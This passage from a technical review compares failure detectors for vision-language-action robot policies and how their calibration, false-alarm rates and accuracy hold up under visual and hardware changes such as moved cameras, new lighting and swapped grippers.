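*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses a VLA's internal features to estimate how likely the robot is to fail. It needs successful and failed rollouts for training, and successful rollouts to set its functional conformal threshold. But one detector can cover many tasks, including some not in its training data.

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailureSpot* that the robot often behaves normally at first, so these labels can make the alarm come too early or too late. Podolinsky and colleagues built VLA-TuG, a detector that learns only from the part of a failed run before the mistake becomes apparent.

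SAFE and VLA-TuG were compared on simulated tasks by the share of failures caught before the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20. The best version of SAFE scored 63 to 65 on familiar tasks but only 30 to 41 on new ones, where VLA-TuG scored 39 to 47. On a real arm with a new task, the scores were 25 and 26, barely better than random flagging.

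### Adding changed scenes to training and calibration

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for changed scenes by giving it examples of them. In simulation, they added distracting objects or reworded the instruction. On a real Franka arm, they used distractors, cluttered backgrounds, novel objects, reworded instructions, and combinations of these. They reran the policy in each altered scene because it might move the robot differently there.

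They then added these rollouts to SAFE's training data, its calibration data, or both. The simulated test used 2,406 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus. The real-world test used stronger changes, including new tasks, lighting and starting poses.

The first table gives the F1 score, averaged over nine alarm levels. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect score is 1.

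| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | Added to training | Added to calibration | Added to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Adding the altered scenes improved SAFE in every row, and most of the gain in F1 came from adding them to training. But on the real π0 policy, which failed in about 58% of the test runs, always predicting failure gave an F1 of 0.73, and no detector scored above 0.67 at any single alarm level. At the level meant to give 10% false alarms, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, which means it caught roughly one failure in ten. Adding altered scenes to training raised the share of failures caught to about one in three.

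The second table gives a measure that the paper calls ROC-AUC.

| Policy | SAFE | Added to training | Added to calibration | Added to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| π0, real | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

These numbers are areas under only part of the ROC curve, so a value below 0.5 does not mean that the detector was worse than chance. The researchers varied the target $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, plotted the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate at each level, and measured the area under that part of the curve. An ordinary AUROC covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1, but this sweep leaves out both ends. If it produced false-alarm rates only from 0.1 to 0.5, a detector that caught 90% of failures throughout would have an area of $0.4\times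 0.9=0.36$.

The area can therefore grow because the alarm levels cover a wider range, even if the detector is no better at separating failures from successes. Adding altered scenes only to calibration does not change the scores. It can change the shape of the moving threshold, which may help a little, but much of the gain in that column could come from the wider range.

The altered scenes also increased the amount of data. For π0 in simulation, the original training set had only 16 failures, and the altered scenes added 15. Some of the benefit may come from having more failures, whatever caused them. For π0 on the real robot, the threshold was based on 14 successes without the altered scenes and 23 with them. The paper's significance tests compare 30 random seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new set of robot runs.

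For more variety, Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried three lighting conditions, three table textures and further changes of wording. Pooling these generally gave worse results than the original distractors and rewordings, except on the area measure for π0. The test mixed many kinds of change, so it does not show whether the lighting examples would help under a new lamp.

Simulated training data helped on the real arm. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real altered scenes had an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs. Both scored below the 0.73 that comes from always predicting failure.

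### Refusing to set a threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold whenever it has enough successful runs, even if the detector is useless. Learn-then-Test, which Podolinsky and colleagues used for VLA-TuG, can return no threshold. An engineer chooses a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures to catch in time. The software then tests each candidate threshold on past successful and failed runs. It accepts only those with strong enough evidence on both targets to ensure a 90% probability that all accepted thresholds meet them.

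This standard is much stricter than the ranking rule. With 80 past successes and a 10% target, the ranking rule allows seven of them to exceed the threshold. The version of Learn-then-Test used for VLA-TuG would allow only one, because it has to rule out a lucky sample and divides its permitted risk among 40 separate searches. It never certified a 10% limit in the experiments.

The table shows results from 14 simulated experiments with different held-out tasks or training data, using a 20% limit on false alarms. Learn-then-Test also had to catch at least 35% of failures in time.

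| Method | Experiments with a threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10% | 16% | 37% |
| Constant conformal | 14 of 14 | 19% | 37% | 62% |
| Functional conformal | 14 of 14 | 18% | 31% | 47% |

On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 71% of the experiments where Learn-then-Test set a threshold, compared with 21% for either conformal method. The new tasks still raised Learn-then-Test's false alarms by about half. They stayed under the limit more often mainly because they had started well below it, which also meant that the method caught fewer failures. The 71% also excludes the seven experiments where the evidence was weakest, because Learn-then-Test set no threshold for them.

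The constant conformal threshold met the limit in only 57% of the experiments on familiar tasks. This is consistent with its guarantee, which concerns the average across experiments, and that average was 19%. An engineer who will calibrate only once may well prefer the stronger guarantee of Learn-then-Test. Neither guarantee formally covers new tasks, and these experiments tested new tasks and skills, not new lamps or backgrounds.

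### A limit on unsafe actions

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies a conformal limit to individual actions. Some systems create several versions of a planned action by adding random noise, then carry out the version that a scoring network scores highest. Even that version may be unsafe. BOKBO predicts whether it will press too hard on an object and blocks the action if the predicted risk is above a threshold. In simulation, this reduced the share of unsafe actions from 8.6% to 3.1% while allowing 80% of actions to be carried out.

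The researchers calibrated BOKBO for a 5% limit and then changed the conditions. They repeated each test with many random splits of the data.

| Condition | Unsafe share of executed actions (median) | Actions executed | Tests within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 78% | 86% |
| Different temperature setting | 4.1% | 71% | 81% |
| New objects | 3.8% | 69% | 78% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 72% | 79% |
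| Noise above the calibrated range | 8.7% | 84% | 34% |

The median unsafe share stayed below the 5% limit under three changes but exceeded it when the noise reached 0.25, above the calibrated maximum of 0.20. At that noise level, BOKBO executed more actions, and more of them were unsafe. In another test, the researchers trained the risk predictor on seven tasks and tried it on three harder ones. They count the limit as met on two of the three, but the median unsafe share exceeded 5% on all three, at 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%.

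The theorem also limits a different quantity from the threshold formula. Under the theorem, at most 5% of executed actions will be unsafe, but the formula limits unsafe executed actions to 5% of all decisions, including refusals. Suppose the risk score were pure noise and 8.6% of actions were unsafe. BOKBO could meet the formula's limit by executing a random 58% of actions, since 58% of 8.6% is 5%. Yet 8.6% of the executed actions would still be unsafe. This may explain why the limit held in only 12% of tests when the researchers used disagreement among the candidate actions as the score. That disagreement closely followed the amount of added noise and had almost no relationship with safety.

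### Preparing for changes in advance

An engineer who expects a red lamp can include red-lit runs in the calibration set. In the invented example, if the 50 white-lit and 50 red-lit successes are pooled, the new threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 peaks. The nine runs above it could easily all be red-lit, in which case the false alarm rate would be 18% under the red lamp and close to zero under the white one. The average would be within the target, but the rate in the red-lit kitchen would still be too high, and the higher threshold would miss more failures in the white-lit one.

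Separate thresholds for each lamp would avoid this, as they did for the towels in FAIL-Detect, but the robot then needs a way to select the right one. Each threshold with a 10% target needs at least nine successful runs. If the robot succeeds only one time in five under the red lamp, collecting them takes about 45 attempts.

Both approaches work only for changes that somebody foresaw. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a slightly wider range of noise than the robot is likely to encounter. This is practical for noise because widening the range only means increasing a single number. It is much harder to define a slightly wider range of kitchens, or to say whether that range would include a skeleton in the background. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse under changes outside their examples, and that adding examples does not restore the formal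 guarantee.

### After the alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. A robot can also move back to an earlier position and try again, ask a person for help, or hand control to another system. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong destination, so the response can fit the problem. In one demonstration, the alarm paused a simulated robot that was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a dish drainer. The system nudged the gripper towards the correct side, and the policy then finished the task. Podolinsky and colleagues showed a few such cases but did not measure how often the corrections work.

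An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. In FIPER's tests, the alarm with separate percentiles came on average 30% of the way through the maximum time allowed, compared with 47% for the functional conformal threshold. For tasks where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment, Römer and colleagues suggest an alarm that needs only one signal, because it is faster and misses fewer failures.

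Elsewhere, false alarms can easily cancel the alarm's benefit. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts a day and fails five times. As in the spilled-pot example, each failure wastes ten minutes and each check takes one. Without an alarm, failures waste 50 minutes a day. An alarm that catches 90% of failures in time and has a 10% false-alarm rate goes off 14 times a day, and about two thirds of those alarms are false. The checks take 14 minutes and the missed failures waste another 5, for a total of 19 minutes.

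If a red lamp raises the false-alarm rate to 40%, the checks take 42.5 minutes and the total rises to 47.5 minutes. If the rate exceeds about 43%, the laboratory would save time by switching the alarm off until it had recorded enough successful runs under the new lamp to recalibrate the alarm.

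## Which visual changes are detected and which lead to failure

An alarm is most useful if it responds to the visual changes that make the robot fail. Moving the camera can cause failure almost every time, whereas a new lamp can set off an alarm without affecting the robot's work. LIBERO-Plus gives the most detailed figures on failure, and VLA-Scope gives detection rates for the same seven kinds of change.

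### What "robot" and "layout" mean

Fei and colleagues define the LIBERO-Plus label "Robot" as a random change to the arm's starting joint angles, but it could be misread as a change in how the arm or gripper looks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same category as "robot appearance or embodiment", which could wrongly lead a reader to think that LIBERO-Plus tests new grippers. *GenPA* (2026) uses the clearer label "Robot Init."

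"Layout" combines two changes. Some tasks add unfamiliar objects to the scene, and others move or turn the target object. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, success rates for five of the policies fell only slightly with extra objects but much more when the target moved. These policies had apparently learned where the target usually stands. A single number for layout therefore averages a fairly harmless change with a harmful one.

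LIBERO-Plus covers three of the five axes in C3's experiment (background, lighting and clutter) and part of a fourth, since it moves target objects but doesn't introduce new ones. It doesn't test gripper appearance.

### Which changes make policies fail

The table shows how many percentage points task success falls with each change, compared with the unchanged scene. The first two columns of losses use results from Fei and colleagues, who tested ten policies, including OpenVLA. The last column averages the losses of six newer policies, each of which Wang and colleagues ran three times.

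| Change | What differs | OpenVLA | Ten policies, 2025 | Six policies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position, angle or distance of the outside camera | 75 | 62 | 39 |
| Robot | Starting joint angles | 72 | 60 | 37 |
| Noise | Blur and other image distortions | 57 | 40 | 15 |
| Layout | Extra objects or a moved target | 45 | 30 | 17 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 72 | 30 | 2 |
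| Language | Wording of the instruction | 50 | 25 | 13 |
| Background | Textures of the room and work surface | 51 | 23 | 10 |

The two studies used somewhat different sets of changed tasks, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. The improvement under new lighting is too large to be explained by the difference in tasks. In 2024, Pumacay and colleagues found that lighting was among the three most damaging changes in The Colosseum, along with distracting objects and the colour of the target. Individual changes reduced the success rates of the five policies they tested by 30% to 50%, and several changes together reduced them by more than 75%. Losses in simulation correlated fairly well with losses on a real arm (R² = 0.614).

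Some recent policies are still sensitive to changes in lighting. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a policy that completed only 53.5% of tasks under new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds, but 77.2% with a moved camera. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images.

Two versions of the same policy can have different weaknesses. The π0.5 policy tested by Wang and colleagues succeeded in 75% of tasks with a new starting pose and 71% with a moved camera. The version trained by Lian, Yu and Zhang (2026) in *Reflective VLA* scored 50% with a new starting pose and 90% with a moved camera. A laboratory therefore has to test its own policy before deciding that a change is harmless.

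Changes can also make each other worse. When Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, success was lower than it would be if the two effects were independent. Moving a robot to another kitchen usually changes the lamp, backdrop and camera position at once, so the losses in the table may understate how much success drops after such a move.

### Why a moved camera does more harm than a new lamp

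Many newer policies have a second camera on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues tested how much it helps by replacing camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when both views were black, but three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks when only the outside view was black. A change in lighting mainly affects the outside view, while the close-up from the wrist stays fairly stable. OpenVLA has no wrist camera, which helps explain why it lost 72 points when the lighting changed. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one.

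Moving the outside camera changes how positions in the picture correspond to positions on the table. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a policy's first planned motion still pointed within about 1° to 4° of the right direction, but the step length was wrong by 17% to 28%, and a gripper that stops short of the pot will fail to grasp it.

Lyu and colleagues then converted the images back to the original viewpoint before passing them to the policy. Across 1,599 camera changes, this raised π0.5's success rate from 76.5% to 95.1% without retraining. Most of π0.5's failures had therefore come from the changed images, not from added task difficulty. OpenVLA improved only from 3.6% to 26.4%.

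### How VLA-Scope detects a changed scene

VLA-Scope's detector uses only the first camera image and the instruction. It averages OpenVLA's image tokens and text tokens separately, which gives two lists of 4,096 numbers each. A logistic regression classifier estimates the probability that the input is shifted, and a second logistic regression predicts the kind of change.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on 500 ordinary inputs and the starting inputs of the 1,400 shifted rollouts. They trained it on nine tasks and tested it on the tenth, holding out each task in turn. The detector separated shifted from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.9454, compared with 0.8176 for the simple novelty score, which measures the distance to the nearest familiar input.

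The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on examples of all seven kinds of change, while the novelty score used only ordinary inputs. There is no evidence that the classifier's higher figure would apply to a change outside those seven, such as a towel placed on the gripper.

The next table gives detection rates at an alarm level that wrongly flagged 6.2% of ordinary inputs. The last column gives results for the six policies that Wang and colleagues tested. Five kinds of change share the number in parentheses, which is their average.

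| Change | Detected | Kind named correctly | Failed, OpenVLA in VLA-Scope | Failed, six policies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 100% | 97% | 77.5% | 42% |
| Robot (starting pose) | 93.5% | 87.5% | (43.9%) | 40% |
| Background | 91% | 94.5% | (43.9%) | 12% |
| Noise | 89% | 90% | (43.9%) | 18% |
| Language | 85% | 100% | (43.9%) | 16% |
| Light | 72.5% | 83.5% | (43.9%) | 5% |
| Layout | 61% | 84.5% | 27.5% | 20% |

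A moved camera was both the easiest change to detect and the most harmful, so an alarm for it is very useful. New backgrounds were almost as easy to detect, but the newer policies usually succeeded despite them. Changed layouts were the hardest to detect, probably partly because the image tokens are averaged and one moved bowl affects only a few of them. Even so, changed layouts were the third most harmful change for the newer policies.

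Adding the instruction to the detector's input raised the number of reworded instructions it detected from 18 to 170 out of 200, but lowered the number of changed layouts it detected from 133 to 122.

Failure rates also depend on how severe the researchers made each change. In tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 99% of the time with a moved camera and 68% with a changed layout, far more often than in VLA-Scope. Zhu and colleagues drew their own sample of changes and used only one of the four LIBERO suites.

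### From a changed scene to a failed task

The detector flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 shifted rollouts. About 51% of these failed, compared with 21% of the 216 it missed, so the changes it missed tended to be less harmful. But it would make a poor failure alarm, because on the shifted rollouts it flagged 77% of the successes as well as 93% of the failures.

VLA-Scope uses a second model to predict failure as the robot moves. This model combines the predicted kind of change, a compressed running average of OpenVLA's internal state, and 14 statistics about the motor commands, such as their average size and how much they differ from one step to the next. Its AUROC rose from 0.685 after 10 actions to 0.850 after 60, compared with 0.806 for the best version of SAFE after 60 actions. The kind of change alone gave an AUROC of 0.674, so much of the useful information came from data collected during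 the attempt.

After 60 actions, the predicted risk was at least 50% in 71% of the attempts that would fail and 12.5% of those that would succeed. By that point, an alarm that stopped the robot the first time the risk reached 50% would have caught 84% of the failures but also stopped 51% of the successful attempts, because the predicted risk in many successful attempts rose briefly and then fell.

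In one attempt under changed lighting, the robot paused while grasping and the risk was 51.6%, but the robot finished the task. In another attempt, with a new background, nothing looked wrong after 60 actions and the risk was 42.1%. The arm then barely moved for more than 100 actions, and the attempt timed out.

### How many alarms would be true

About 74% of the inputs in the VLA-Scope test were shifted. A robot that works in the same kitchen every day would meet far fewer. Suppose 5% of its scenes are shifted, with the same mixture of changes as in the test. The share of alarms that correctly signal a changed scene is then

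$$\frac{0.05\times 0.8457}{0.05\times 0.8457+0.95\times 0.062}\approx 0.42,$$

where 0.8457 is the overall detection rate. In 1,000 scenes, the detector would correctly flag about 42 of the 50 shifted ones and wrongly flag about 59 of the 950 ordinary ones.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common shifted scenes are. It was 97% in the VLA-Scope test, but would be 12% if only 1% of scenes were shifted. For 80% of alarms to be true when 5% of scenes are shifted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6.2% to about 1.1% with no loss of detections.

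If half of the flagged shifted scenes lead to failure, as in VLA-Scope, only about 21 of the 101 alarms would come before a failure in a shifted scene. A few of the other alarms might come before failures in ordinary scenes by coincidence.

### A warning signal inside OpenVLA

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's internal activity shows that a failure is close. They ran each of five long LIBERO tasks 20 times per condition. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image.

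They then trained a probe, another logistic regression, on the activity in one layer of the network to pick out the steps shortly before a failure. Within the failed attempts with the black rectangle, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. A simpler signal, the variation in OpenVLA's actions when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

The probe would probably score much lower than 0.972 on a new attempt. The training and test runs used the same tasks, stored starting positions and random seed. In a simulator, two such runs can be nearly identical, so the probe could score well by memorising when the training attempts failed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and say that a proper test needs new starting positions or seeds. The probe might also have learned to track progress through the task, since the steps just before a failure tend to come late in an attempt.

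The same probe had an AUROC of 0.689 when the researchers shifted the whole image horizontally or vertically instead of covering part of it. It had therefore learned to detect more than the black rectangle, although the starting positions were the same.

It also gave frequent warnings, starting an average of 3.32 per unaltered attempt when the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered runs. Some of these warnings may have been correct, because the robot often fails even with normal images. But the researchers counted them on the same runs they had used to set the threshold, so the number could be higher on new runs.

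Wrongly flagging even a small share of hundreds of steps causes several interruptions. The probe's average precision, roughly the share of flagged steps that preceded a failure, was only 0.352.

The robot had no failures in 100 attempts with shifted colours, so the probe had nothing to detect. With normal colours, it failed in 43 of 100 attempts. The colour shift is unlikely to have prevented every failure, so those runs may have differed in some other way.

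### What happens when the gripper looks different

In C3's experiment, a towel or plush toy on the gripper made the video model uncertain, but that test did not involve a policy. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) provide the best evidence for policies in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*. In simulation, they separated a gripper's appearance from its physics by showing the policy one gripper while the arm used another. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts when they replaced the usual Panda gripper with an industrial one, the OnRobot 2FG7.

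| Gripper | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| New appearance and new physics | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| New appearance only | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
| New physics only | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |

The new appearance alone made X-VLA and π0.5 fail almost completely. GR00T and τ0 performed better with the new appearance but badly with the new physics. Hwang and colleagues confirmed the role of appearance by pasting the original gripper back into the wrist camera's image. In a separate run of the appearance-only test, this raised X-VLA's successes from 0 to 92 and π0.5's from 0 to 76.

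Painting the industrial grippers in the Panda's colours did not help, and a gripper that hid less of the scene than the Panda also failed, so colour or a blocked view alone does not explain the failures. The new gripper's fingertips also appeared 42 mm beyond the pads that touched the object, so a policy that judged distance from the picture would have stopped in the wrong place. A thin towel might not mislead the policy in the same way.

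Hwang and colleagues also tested whether an engineer could predict the drop in success from the first image. They measured how far the policy's internal representation of the wrist image shifted when the hardware changed. For the four policies with wrist cameras, larger shifts correlated with larger drops in success (rank correlations between −0.54 and −0.76). But when they used this measure to predict whether success would drop significantly, it did better than always giving the more common answer for only one policy, X-VLA.

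The measure also did not detect physical problems. For GR00T, the new gripper's physics changed the representation by 0.002, while a different arm changed it by 0.004. Yet GR00T usually failed with the new physics and usually succeeded with the different arm.

Other hardware faults don't change the first image. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) rotated the direction in which the arm carried out its commands, as a badly calibrated camera might. This lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 75%, averaged over five levels of severity. A detector like VLA-Scope's first stage could not detect such a fault, because it checks only the scene before the arm moves. When Lian and colleagues gave a policy a record of its recent actions and the camera images that followed, its success rate under a similar fault rose from 55.2% to 61.3%.

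Cui and colleagues point out that earlier robustness benchmarks for VLA models did not test changes to the end-effector. They made the gripper's pads up to 25% smaller or larger, which lowered the performance of eight policies by an average of about 9 percentage points. Resizing the pads changed how the gripper touched objects as well as how it looked, so the test does not isolate the effect of appearance.

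Other researchers have tried to make policies work with different grippers. *Cloak* (2026) masks the end-effector out of the images the policy receives. *Gripper-aware Vision Language Action Models* (2026) instead gives the policy information about which gripper it has. Hwang and colleagues also cite the ZETA study, which found that logos and colours on the robot had little effect on policies trained with many different robots.

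There is therefore little evidence on gripper appearance. Only the simulated gripper swaps by Hwang and colleagues clearly separate the effects of appearance from those of physics, and these swaps used complete industrial grippers, not a familiar gripper with something soft attached. No study appears to have measured how often a robot policy fails with a towel on its gripper, or how often a monitor would detect the towel.
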